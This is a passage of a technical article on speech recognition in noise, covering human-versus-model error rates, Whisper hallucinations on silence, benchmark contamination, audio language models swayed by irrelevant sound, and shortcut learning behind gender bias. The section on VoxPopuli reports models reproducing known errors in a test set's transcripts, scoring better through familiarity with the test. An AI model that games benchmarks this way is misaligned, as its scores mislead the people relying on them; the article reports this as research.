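| QuartzNet | 5.4% | 41.8% | 36.4 |

In noise, Parakeet made about a third as many errors as the listeners, and wav2vec 2.0 made twice as many as the listeners. Most of wav2vec 2.0's errors can't be due to information lost to the noise, since the listeners and Parakeet did far better on the same recordings.

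The listeners came from diverse backgrounds, and a group of native speakers might have done better. Their WER of 4.9% on clean speech also suggests that some mistakes were unrelated to hearing. But the gap between 14.4% and 5.0% is too large to dismiss, so a word people can't make out may still be recoverable. Parakeet may have recovered some words from learned patterns of English rather than from the sound, though the sentences in each recording were largely unrelated, which left less context to use.

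A simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Information Loss in the Human Auditory System* (2018), listeners and computer classifiers had to identify a word from a list of ten. The classifiers got half of the words right at an SNR about 8 dB lower than people needed, or about six times as much noise power. A list of ten words offers almost no grammar or context to exploit, so the classifiers' advantage must have come from the sound. A careful listener's error rate is therefore a reasonable standard for a recogniser, but not the lowest rate possible.

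### Where listeners still win

*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native speakers of British English with wav2vec 2.0 and two sizes of Whisper in pub noise and in "speech-shaped" noise, a steady sound with the same balance of frequencies as speech. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Outperforms Humans in Understanding Speech*, Whisper outperformed the listeners in most conditions but not in pub noise.

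This gives better evidence than the video clips do that background voices are a particular problem, because the researchers set the SNR themselves and tested the same systems in both kinds of noise. It dates from 2024, though, and newer recognisers may have closed the gap.

Echo may be another weak point. In *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper with a measure audiologists use for people, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at which a listener recognises half of the words. A higher value means worse hearing. On US English sentences with unpredictable wording and no echo, the largest Whisper model scored like a person with mild hearing loss.

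Whisper did 4.9 dB worse on German speech, which had to be about three times as powerful, relative to the noise, for Whisper to get half of the words right. In rooms with echo, again with German speech, Whisper did at least 5.9 dB worse than human listeners. One likely reason is that a person can use the differences between what reaches each ear to separate a voice from noise elsewhere in the room, whereas Whisper works from a single audio channel.

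Hoffner and colleagues also used the difference between the languages to estimate how well Whisper would recognize US English without echo, and concluded that it could outperform people with normal hearing. This is hard to reconcile with the finding of mild hearing loss unless the estimate applies to more predictable sentences, where what Whisper has learned about English would help more. If so, the comparison between people and machines depends on what the speaker says as well as on the noise.

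*Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* found that Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners on second-language speech, but its transcripts differed substantially from theirs, especially at low signal-to-noise ratios.

Patman and Chodroff found a similar difference, according to a University of Zurich press release. When listeners couldn't make out a whole sentence, they tended to write down a fragment. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, while Whisper usually produced a complete, grammatical sentence but was more likely to fill the gaps with completely wrong information. Whisper's errors can do more harm than an equal number of human ones because its fluent sentences don't show readers that something went wrong, as fragments or gibberish would.

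### Does added noise predict performance in real rooms?

Parakeet v3's results on real meetings suggest that an artificial noise test covers only part of what makes speech hard to recognize. Its WER on AMI, a standard collection of meeting recordings, is 11.39% with no added noise. That is almost as high as its WER on audiobooks at −5 dB, even though NVIDIA included AMI recordings in the training data. Much of the difficulty comes from people interrupting each other, trailing off and correcting themselves, rather than from background sound.

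Adding noise to audiobooks measures how much noise harms recognition when the speech is otherwise easy to recognize. The harm could be greater when the speech is already hard to follow. Adding the noise after recording also leaves the voice unchanged, whereas people in a noisy room speak louder and more slowly, which makes them easier to understand. An artificial test could therefore overstate or understate the errors in a real café.

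Familiar test recordings create a further problem. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), also at Hume AI, examined 11 open recognisers on VoxPopuli, a widely used set of European Parliament speeches. VoxPopuli's official transcripts contain many errors. They regularly omit the "thank you" when a speaker opens with "thank you, Mr President". A recogniser that transcribes such passages correctly loses marks.

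The researchers found these errors by looking for places where four recognisers all disagreed with the official transcript in the same way. Human annotators had made the same correction in 93% of cases. The six models with the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced between 18% and 30% of the errors, while models with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. The six include Parakeet v2, which did well against human listeners.

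The errors affect about 3% of the words in the transcripts, so reproducing 18% to 30% of them lowers a model's WER by roughly 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. This difference is large enough to change a ranking but small compared with the effect of loud noise.

These models can transcribe the words correctly. Many reproduced far fewer of the errors when a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences, and five of the models did so when the researchers added a few seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of the original clip. Something in the sound of the recordings, such as the voices or the acoustics of the chamber, must therefore trigger the errors.

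LibriSpeech may have a similar problem, though the evidence is weaker. Lebryk and colleagues silenced numbers in the recordings and checked whether the models transcribed them anyway. The top models did so for about 40% of the numbers in LibriSpeech. Several models did so only slightly less often on new audiobook recordings, so familiarity with the test set probably explains just a small part of the 40%.

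Adding noise to VoxPopuli stopped some models from reproducing the errors, but others still reproduced them even with noise and echo. Either outcome can distort a noise test built from old recordings. If the noise removes the familiar cue, the WER rises partly because the model has lost its unfair advantage, so the test exaggerates the harm from noise. If the cue survives, the model scores better than it would on new noisy recordings.

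The NVIDIA test and Goswami's both add sound to LibriSpeech, so this objection applies to them. It is unlikely to account for much of a rise from 2% to 12%, but it could affect comparisons between systems that differ by half a point. Lebryk and colleagues recommend private test sets, which are harder to leak or game. The test set in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* is private, but its noisy clips come from public online videos, so some recognisers could have been trained on the same recordings. The clips also have no noise-free versions, so there is no way to tell from them how many of the errors the noise caused. Measuring that would require new, unpublished speech recorded in the same room with and without the noise.

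## Can background sound add words or change a model's answers?

Besides misrecognising words in noisy audio, a speech recogniser sometimes outputs a fluent sentence that nobody said. This is called a hallucinated transcript, and it happens most often where a recording contains no speech. Background sound can also affect audio language models, which take sound as input and answer questions or follow instructions. Their answers can change even when the question is written and the sound is unrelated to it.

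### How silence becomes a sentence

Whisper's decoder chooses each token using the encoder's summary of the sound, x, and the tokens already in the transcript. The probability of a whole transcript y is therefore a product with one factor per token:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

When someone speaks clearly, x makes one continuation far more likely than the rest. Silence and steady noise don't, so the next token depends mostly on what usually follows the previous ones. For example, "for" is likely after "thanks", and "watching" is likely after "thanks for". The result is grammatical because each step follows patterns in the training text.

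The correct transcript of a silent recording is empty, so the decoder has to choose the end-of-text token immediately. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, argues that Whisper is bad at stopping because its training consisted of writing fluent text. Many newer recognisers learned from Whisper's transcripts. Their developers cut the recordings down to speech and filtered out the hallucinations, which left almost no examples with an empty transcript.

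The type of decoder seems to matter too. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) tested two recognisers on UrbanSound8K, a collection of city sounds such as drills and sirens. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of the clips, compared with 13.52% for Conformer-CTC, whose decoder predicts each piece of text independently. Most of Whisper's outputs were short, and the output was "so" for 55.2% of the clips.

A speech recogniser can lose information from the audio without inventing fluent text. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) skipped the last stage of the encoder in two recognisers. Nearly every transcript went wrong, but the output was garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 outputs they judged was a fluent fabrication. One of the recognisers had a decoder that uses its own earlier output, so that feature alone isn't enough to cause fluent inventions either.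 They probably also require a decoder that has learned a lot about language, as Whisper's did from its web audio.

### What Whisper invented in 2023

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with a control group and with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Invented text tended to differ between runs, so the researchers checked by hand the recordings whose two transcripts disagreed and contained more words than the speaker had said.

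Whisper hallucinated at least once on 187 recordings, or 1.4%. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added part of a recipe, with softened butter in one run and egg wash in the other. Another speaker broke off while retelling Cinderella, and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" The true rate was probably higher, because the search missed any invented text that was the same in both runs.

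Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 transcripts with invented text to be harmful. In 19% of the 312, the invented text included violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. In 13% it included made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and in 8% it imitated an authority, for example by giving a website to visit.

Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the control group's. Pauses probably explain part of this gap, because an average of 41% of each recording in the aphasia group contained no voice, compared with 15% in the control group. In the paper's regression, raising the share without voice from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of a hallucination by about 1.3. Having aphasia multiplies them by a further 1.4, although that estimate narrowly misses statistical significance.

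In spring 2023, the 187 recordings produced invented text in 312 of 374 runs. By December, only 12 of the recordings still triggered a hallucination, a drop too large for chance to explain. Koenecke and colleagues think an update to Whisper in late November caused it.

They also gave the 187 recordings to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, found no hallucinations, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. This comparison favours the other services, because the researchers had chosen the recordings because Whisper failed on them, and another system might fail on different ones.

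A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), partly fixes this. They used transcripts that six services had made in October 2023 from 6,185 recordings. They confirmed hallucinations in 56 of Whisper's transcripts (0.9%), 53 of them from speakers with aphasia. They found none in the other five services' transcripts, but they only spot-checked those.

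The follow-up also analyzes pauses and background noise separately. Recordings with more pauses had more hallucinations in every version of the analysis. Louder background noise was linked to hallucinations in the main version, but the link was not significant once the researchers distinguished between kinds of aphasia.

Even a rate of 1% matters in medical transcripts. Mei and colleagues cite press reports that a tool built on Whisper had transcribed more than 7 million doctor visits. In one of their examples, a speaker mentions having had a viral illness, and Whisper adds that the speaker took "Hyperactivated Antibiotics", a drug that doesn't exist.

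### "Thanks for watching"

In recordings of speech, it can be hard to tell an invention from a badly recognised word. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, avoided this by using only audio without speech, so that any word in the transcript was an error. They gave Whisper large-v3 301,317 files of animals, machines, weather, artificial noise and silence. Whisper produced words for 40.3% of them. These are some of its commonest outputs, along with two longer ones:

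| Output | Share of all hallucinations |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.8% |
| thanks for watching | 10.3% |
| so | 3.8% |
| thank you for watching | 2.6% |
| the | 2.5% |
| i'm not sure what i'm doing here | 0.5% |
| subtitles by the amara org community | 0.5% |

Ten outputs made up more than half of all the hallucinations. Several are typical of online video, and the last is a credit that subtitlers add. Barański and colleagues attribute this to Whisper's training on video transcripts. These captions often appear at the end of a video, when there may be only music or silence, so Whisper may have learned to associate them with audio that has no speech.

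The kind of sound made only a modest difference, with rates ranging from 31% for environmental background to 49% for sounds with no clear source. Clip length mattered more. When the researchers cut or extended 200 of the sounds, Whisper produced words for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second versions. The same sound often led to different text at different lengths.

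### Noise or the gap between words?

In another experiment, the researchers tested whether noise causes hallucinations in transcripts of ordinary speech. They took 80 recordings of about ten seconds each that Whisper had transcribed correctly, and added non-speech sounds before the speech, after it or both. In half of the tests, the noise also ran underneath the speech, at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 9 dB. The table gives the share of transcripts in which they detected a hallucination.

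| Length of each added sound | No noise under the speech | Noise under the speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 second | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 seconds | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| 20 seconds | 27.8% | 30.6% |
| 30 seconds | 44.5% | 46.1% |

Noise under the speech had almost no effect, while long stretches without speech had a large one. In a separate comparison, adding pure silence led to hallucinations in 17.1% of transcripts, compared with 21.1% for non-speech sounds. So gaps in the speech trigger most of these hallucinations, whether silent or filled with other sounds. Noise much louder than 9 dB might have more effect, because it could hide the speech completely and turn the whole recording into a gap.

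The search detected only repeated phrases and text on a list of known hallucinations, so these figures leave out other invented text. Whisper processes sound in 30-second windows, and Barański and colleagues suspect that the extra rules it applies to longer recordings contribute to the rise in hallucinations.

### Do current recognisers still do this?

In tests published in September 2026, Whisper large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. Barański and colleagues had excluded music because they couldn't reliably remove songs with vocals, and any such songs left in these tests might inflate the music figure. Whisper large-v3 is no longer the most accurate speech recogniser, but people still downloaded it about 4.6 million times a month in 2026, by Zolkepli's count.

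The same Whisper model produced words for 40% of non-speech files in one study and 90% in another. The studies used different sounds and software settings. Barański and colleagues left most of Whisper's settings at their defaults, and the standard software includes checks that discard unlikely text. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models at scale, doesn't offer these checks. The checks may account for much of the gap.

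The measured rate also depends on what counts as a hallucination. Zolkepli's figure for large-v3 rises to 100% on all three sets if a lone full stop counts as output. *AURA* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations, reports a rate for Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K of 98.0% for raw output and 89.2% for standardised text.

These figures don't show how often users would see a hallucination, because people seldom transcribe recordings of rain. Zolkepli also searched 8,000-clip samples from several audio collections for two clear signs of hallucination: words where a speech detector found no voice, and a token repeated six or more times in a row. Large-v3 produced one of these on 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of unsorted YouTube audio, compared with 2.9% for recorded meetings and 0.05% for European Parliament speeches. A developer who tests a recogniser only on well-prepared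 speech could easily conclude that it doesn't hallucinate.

By 2026, researchers had found the problem in many other recognisers:

- *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, tested newer systems on recordings of noise alone. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%.
- *HALAS* (2026) is a collection of errors that people labelled by hand in the output of several modern recognisers. Every one of them hallucinated, on 21.4% to 43.8% of the recordings. The audio was very difficult, however, with word error rates (WERs) from 31% to 110%.
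- *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) used two audio language models, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, as transcribers. Hallucinations were rare on parliamentary speeches but reached 20% on CallHome, a noisier collection of telephone calls.

These rates are based on different recordings and definitions, so they can't be used to rank the systems. They do show that hallucinated transcripts are not specific to OpenAI's models, although they may have been in 2023.

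### Detecting speech before transcribing

If most hallucinations occur where nobody is speaking, one remedy is to remove those parts before transcription. A voice activity detector is a small program that marks the speech in a recording, so that only those parts go to the recogniser. Barański and colleagues compared two detectors with a filter that deletes repeated text and known hallucinations from the transcript. The table shows their results for speech with non-speech sounds added before or after it.

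| Method | Hallucinations detected | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper alone | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| WebRTC detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Filter on the transcript | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero detector and filter | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The Silero detector removed nearly all the detected hallucinations, while the WebRTC detector removed fewer than half. The filter's perfect score means little, because the researchers used the same list of phrases to delete hallucinations and to count them. Its WER of 17.1% is more informative and shows that many other errors remained.

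Even the best combination left 6.5% of words wrong, although the test was built from speech that Whisper could transcribe correctly. Some of the remaining errors may come from words that the detector cut off. A filter also deletes "thanks for watching" when somebody really says it. Barański and colleagues kept everyday phrases such as "thank you" off their list for this reason, so the filter can't remove Whisper's most common hallucination.

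### Can the recogniser learn to stay silent?

Another approach is to change the recogniser itself. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that activity inside Whisper's encoder helps predict whether the model will hallucinate. Adjusting that activity reduced Whisper large-v3's hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3%, with only a small loss of accuracy on speech.

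Training on non-speech audio with empty transcripts can reduce hallucinations further. The simplest version in *AURA* adjusts only three small components of the decoder. It lowers the hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K from 89.2% to 2.1%, while the WER on audiobooks rises only from 1.9% to 2.1%. Training for too long makes speech transcription less accurate, though. With another method, 25 passes over the training data lowered the hallucination rate to 1.0% but raised the WER to 15.2%.

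Audiobook tests may not reveal all the speech that a model misses, because audiobooks consist of long, continuous sentences. Zolkepli tested two versions of Whisper that a Malaysian group had trained further on data that included non-speech audio. One matched large-v3 on audiobooks, with a WER of 3.5%, but recovered only 31% of short phrases spoken on their own, against 70% for large-v3. The other wrote words for 16.7% of silent clips, the lowest rate in the test, but returned nothing for 58% of clips of repeated speech. These models seem to have learned to write less in general, rather than to recognise silence. They had also specialised in Malay, which may explain some of the lost phrases, since the test covered 83 languages.

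Zolkepli's remedy is to train on both silence and synthesised speech of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The model learns to transcribe these phrases when somebody says them and to output nothing when nobody is speaking. Across 33 training setups, adding the spoken phrases improved recovery in 32 and reduced the number of words output on voice-free audio in 31.

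The paper's best model is one of the two exceptions to the second result. It produced words for 47.8% of difficult voice-free clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases. The same setup trained without spoken phrases produced words for 15.0% of the clips and recovered 51.1% of the phrases. Adding the phrases to the training data therefore gave a much better compromise but did not remove the trade-off. The gain in recovery may be smaller on real speech, because the test phrases came from the same list and synthesisers as the training phrases.

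### When the background is real speech

Neither silence training nor a speech detector helps when the unwanted sound is a person talking. In December 2025, the television station FOX 13 reported that a draft police report in Utah had said an officer turned into a frog. Software had written the draft from body-camera audio, and a film was playing in the background. Accounts agree that the film's soundtrack ended up in the report but disagree about which film it was.

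If so, the words were in the recording and the recogniser was right to detect speech, so the transcript was not hallucinated. The mistake came afterwards, when the software treated a line from a film as an event at the scene. Preventing this would require either software that can work out who is speaking and whether the words are part of the incident, or an officer who reads the draft before filing it.

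### Irrelevant sound and written questions

An audio language model does both steps itself, processing the sound and producing the answer. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) gave six open models written questions along with five seconds of irrelevant audio to test whether it affected their answers. The audio was silence, a faint artificial hiss or an everyday sound such as rain or an animal. The hiss was at −40 dBFS, about 1% of the maximum amplitude that a digital recording can hold.

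The question is written, so background sound can't hide any of it. A perfect model would therefore give the same answer with or without the sound, just as it would if a pronoun were swapped.

The table shows accuracy for two of the models on school maths problems (GSM8K) and science questions (ARC-Challenge). The figure in brackets is the share of questions on which the model's answer went from right to wrong or wrong to right, compared with no audio. This is a little lower than the flip rate because it leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another.

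| Model and test | No audio | Silence | Hiss | Everyday sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, maths | 79.2% | 79.2% (10.2%) | 78.6% (9.6%) | 77.9% (10.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, science | 77.8% | 77.7% (9.0%) | 77.1% (10.1%) | 76.5% (11.4%) |
| Phi-4-multimodal, maths | 81.2% | 80.2% (13.0%) | 80.3% (14.4%) | 79.0% (14.6%) |
| Phi-4-multimodal, science | 78.8% | 76.3% (15.7%) | 74.4% (16.6%) | 75.4% (16.2%) |

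Five seconds of silence changed the outcome on 9% to 16% of questions, though accuracy barely changed in most cases. Longer and louder sounds had larger effects, in tests with up to 30 seconds of audio and hiss as loud as −20 dBFS. Larger models were more stable than smaller ones of the same design. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest has 24 billion parameters, so the strongest current systems may be less sensitive.

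### Is it the sound, or are the answers unstable anyway?

Both models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes in the table. General instability might explain them, but Li and colleagues didn't include a paraphrase baseline to measure it.

Comparing the irrelevant sounds with each other provides a partial control. Replacing silence with hiss changed Qwen's outcome on 5.7% of maths problems and 4.8% of science questions, and Phi's on 8.3% and 11.3%. This swap caused between half and three quarters as many changes as adding silence to a question that had no audio, so much of the effect looks like general instability. The rest may come from the presence of any audio, which alters the format of the model's input.

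As with the triage decisions, the direction of the changes shows more clearly whether the sound had an effect. When Qwen received silence with the maths problems, 134 outcomes changed, 67 from right to wrong and 67 from wrong to right, which is what instability alone would produce. When Phi received hiss with the science questions, 194 outcomes changed, 123 of them from right to wrong. Chance would very rarely produce such an uneven split, so the hiss did make Phi's answers worse.

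A further experiment supports this. Li and colleagues had each model answer every question eight times, with some randomness, and took the most common answer. This cancels out much of the random variation, and the share of changed outcomes fell in every condition. They conclude that voting makes the models more robust. On science questions, however, voting increased Phi's loss of accuracy from 4.4 to 6.3 percentage points with hiss and from 3.4 to 7.5 points with everyday sounds, because it improved Phi's accuracy much more without audio than with it. Qwen lost at most 1.7 points with voting, so irrelevant sound does little consistent harm to that model.

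Li and colleagues also tried telling the models to focus on whichever input contained useful information, but this made no consistent difference.

### Questions asked aloud in noise

Noise harms a model's answers far more when they depend on the recording. In *RSA-Bench* (2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested 11 audio language models on clean recordings and on copies with one to four overlapping background sounds, such as thunder, barking dogs, typing or children playing. The table shows some of the results.

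| Task and model | Clean | 1 sound | 2 sounds | 3 sounds | 4 sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken maths problems, GPT-4o-Audio | 93% | 49% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| Spoken maths problems, Qwen3-Omni | 91% | 63% | 40% | 18% | 5% |
| Spoken question answering, GPT-4o-Audio (score) | 86.6 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 83.4 | 79.2 |
| Spoken question answering, Qwen3-Omni (score) | 81.0 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 75.7 | 73.5 |
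| Recognising the speaker's gender, Qwen3-Omni (score) | 95.9 | 92.5 | 91.3 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| Transcription, Qwen3-Omni (WER) | 1.7% | 5.7% | 48.4% | 259.6% | 557.2% |

The noise levels are uncertain. The paper describes scaling each sound to the same power as the speech, which would give an SNR of 0 dB for one sound and about −6 dB for four. But it also says the scaling factor was fixed at 1, which would leave the sounds at their original volume.

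The table doesn't fit well with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that noise harms reasoning much more than perception. Transcription, which they class as perception, collapses, while spoken question answering, which they class as reasoning, holds up until there are three or four sounds. A simpler explanation is that the tasks differ in how much of the speech the model has to hear correctly. It can recognise a speaker's gender from any few seconds of the voice, but mishearing a single number is enough to get a maths problem wrong.

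Transcription errors alone could explain most of Qwen3-Omni's lost answers, without any damage to the model's reasoning. With one background sound, it gets 5.7% of words wrong. If a maths problem has five words that must all be right, and errors affect each independently, about 25% of problems will contain at least one such error. Qwen3-Omni lost 31% of its correct answers. The comparison is rough because the 5.7% and 31% figures come from different recordings.

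The study has no human listeners, so nobody knows how many of the problems a person could still have solved.

Qwen3-Omni, an audio language model, also showed hallucination-like behaviour in its transcripts. Its WER of 557% means it added at least four and a half words for every word in the recording. It was the most accurate transcriber of the 11 with one background sound and the least accurate with four.

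Removing the noise first didn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tried four standard noise-removal methods, which often made the results worse, apparently because they also distort the speech. Barański and colleagues found that Whisper still hallucinated after they applied a noise-removal program.

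## Why do models rely on cues that should not matter?

Training strengthens a model's reliance on any cue that helps it predict the labels of its training examples. If a pronoun or the hum of a recording room happens to appear more often with one label than another, a model that uses that cue will score better on those examples.

### A toy classifier

Suppose a classifier only checks which words a hotel review contains, and its training set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. "She" occurs in 6% of the positive reviews and 4% of the negative ones, and "he" occurs in 4% of the positive and 6% of the negative. The reason could be as trivial as one popular receptionist who was a woman. The classifier gives each word a weight, the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates:

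weight of "she" = ln(0.06 / 0.04) = +0.41

weight of "he" = ln(0.04 / 0.06) = −0.41

The classifier adds up the weights of the words in a review. The sum s is the log-odds of "positive", so the probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Swapping "she" for "he" therefore lowers the log-odds by about 0.81 in any review, but whether the label changes depends on the other words.

| Sum of the other words' weights | Positive, with "she" | Positive, with "he" |
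|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 53% | 33% |
| +4 | 99% | 97% |

The cue flips the prediction for the review with log-odds of −0.3 but not for the one at +4. A flip is possible only if the other words alone would put the probability between 40% and 60%, so a weak cue can change the prediction only in close cases. In the biographies of professors and nurses, the log-odds likewise shifted consistently, but very few predictions flipped.

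In the classifier's training data, 60% of the reviews that contain "she" are positive, so "positive" is the better guess when the other words don't help. A test set from the same source would have the same imbalance, so the pronoun would help there too. The problem appears only when someone swaps the pronouns or tests the classifier on reviews from another source. The word-count baseline in the 2018 sentiment contest probably learned to rely on gender in much the same way.

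Language models vary the weight they give each word, and they may rely on weak cues when they have no stronger ones. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022), a study of gendered pronouns, describes irrelevant features as a "method of last resort" for models when the text doesn't make a person's gender clear.

### Shortcut learning

Researchers call a rule like this a shortcut. It works on data similar to the training data, but it isn't the rule the developers wanted. Geirhos and colleagues described the problem in 2020. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) summarises their argument that many rules can do well on test data from the same source as the training data, but only some of them match the intended solution.

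D'Amour and colleagues describe a program that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs. It relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink was excellent evidence in the training photographs, perhaps better than anything they showed of the skin, since a doctor may know things that a photograph doesn't show. But a clinic would use the program before a doctor had judged the lesion, when there is no ink.

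The ink is a non-robust cue in the sense used here. Ilyas and colleagues use the similar term "non-robust features" in a narrower technical sense in their work on adversarial examples.

### Is any single word safe to rely on?

A pronoun is an obvious example of an irrelevant word in a hotel review. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues more broadly that in a test of language understanding, no single word should indicate the answer on its own, even a word like "amazing" in a film review. A reviewer can write that a film was amazing, that it was anything but amazing, or that its trailer was amazing and the rest a waste of time, so a reader has to work out the meaning from the whole sentence.

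They define a competency problem as a task in which each word, taken alone, leaves every label equally likely. With two labels, that means:

P(positive | the text contains the word) = 0.5

Real collections of text break this rule because people choose what to write and what to include. Gardner and colleagues represent such choices with a simple model. A collector draws texts from a perfectly balanced source, but discards a share r of the negative texts that contain a certain word. Among the texts with that word, the proportion of positive ones is then:

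P(positive | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is one third, the result is 0.6, which is the imbalance of "she" in the toy classifier. This can happen without anyone deliberately discarding texts, because the model describes any habit that makes one combination of word and label rarer than it should be.

Collecting more text in the same way doesn't help. Gardner and colleagues measure the strength of the evidence for an imbalance with a z-score:

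z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

Here p is the observed proportion of positive texts among the n texts that contain the word. If p is 0.6, z is 2 with 100 texts and 20 with 10,000. The imbalance is the same size in both cases, but the evidence for it is much stronger in the larger collection, so a model trained on that collection can learn it more reliably.

They ran this test on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, a model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Many of the 28,000 different words were linked to one of the three labels, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. Some links were obvious, such as "nobody" with contradiction, but the list also included "for", "to", "there" and "near", which occur so often that even a slight imbalance is statistically significant.

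Models trained on such data learn these links. Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to ALBERT, a small language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly linked to it with the 50 least linked. On average, the probability ALBERT assigned to the label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the most strongly linked words. The gap was only 2.2 points for a different model trained on a dataset about a hundredth the size. One-word inputs are unrealistic, though, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the models may treat the same words differently within a sentence.

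The claim that every such link is spurious depends on the goal. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting film reviews, and treat it as a distraction only when testing whether a machine understands language. The pronoun is a spurious cue even without their broader claim, because a person's gender has no bearing on whether a hotel was clean. But nothing in the training data marks this difference between the two words. Both appear more often with positive labels, so a learning method that sees only texts and labels has no basis for using one and ignoring the other.

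### Equal test scores, different use of gender

In the toy classifier and the skin cancer program, the unwanted cue improves accuracy, so any good learning method would use it. D'Amour and colleagues argue that many failures have another cause, which they call underspecification. One training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere. The developer gets one of these models based on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting weights, among other things.

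To test this, they trained five copies of the language model BERT on the same text, changing only the random seed. They then trained each copy further for specific tasks, 20 times per task with different seeds, giving 100 models per task. One task was to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, and another was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning.

D'Amour and colleagues also ran two gender tests designed by other researchers. In the pronoun test, each sentence mentions two people, one of them identified by profession, and the wording makes clear whom the pronoun means. They measured how much the probability that a model linked the pronoun to the person with the profession changed between "he" and "she". In the similarity test, they checked whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They then calculated how closely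 the gaps in both tests followed the percentage of women in each profession in US employment statistics.

| Task | Score on the ordinary test | Correlation of the gender gaps with employment statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 correlation with human ratings | 0.3 to 0.7 |

The ordinary test scores are almost identical, but the correlations with employment statistics vary by a factor of about two. Across the 100 models, test scores were also only weakly related to the strength of the gender association, with a rank correlation of 0.08 for pronouns and 0.21 for similarity. A developer who picked the most accurate model would therefore get an almost random amount of gender association.

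Models trained from the same copy of BERT tended to resemble each other on the gender tests, so some of the differences between models arose before any training on the task. On StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes, the overall scores of the five original copies spanned 3.35 points. This was a wider range than that of the top six models on the test's public ranking in October 2020, even though those six differed in size, design and training data. A model's published bias score may therefore depend partly on the random seed used in its training.

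These correlations measure how consistently a model's gaps follow the employment statistics, not how large the gaps are, so a model whose probabilities hardly moved could still have a correlation of 0.5. All of the correlations are positive. If the seed alone determined how the models use gender, some of them should have gone against the stereotypes, so something in the training text must move them all in the same direction. BERT is tiny by 2026 standards, and repeating the experiment with a large current model would mean paying to train it several times.

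### Changing the pronouns in the training text

If models learn to link professions to genders from their training text, editing that text should weaken the link. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tried this with two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its training text and copies of the model saved during training.

The researchers started with sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The model had to say which profession the pronoun referred to. They picked pairs of sentences where the model got the one whose pronoun matched the stereotype for that profession right and the other wrong.

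Next, they went back to an earlier saved copy of the model. They took the training text that came after that point and swapped the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned the stereotyped professions. They then repeated that stretch of training on the edited text. Because even identical training runs gave slightly different models, they trained three times on the edited text and also repeated the training on the original text.

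| Model and professions | Sentence pairs tested | Documents edited | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, mostly male professions | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion parameters, mostly female professions | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, mostly male professions | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, mostly female professions | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

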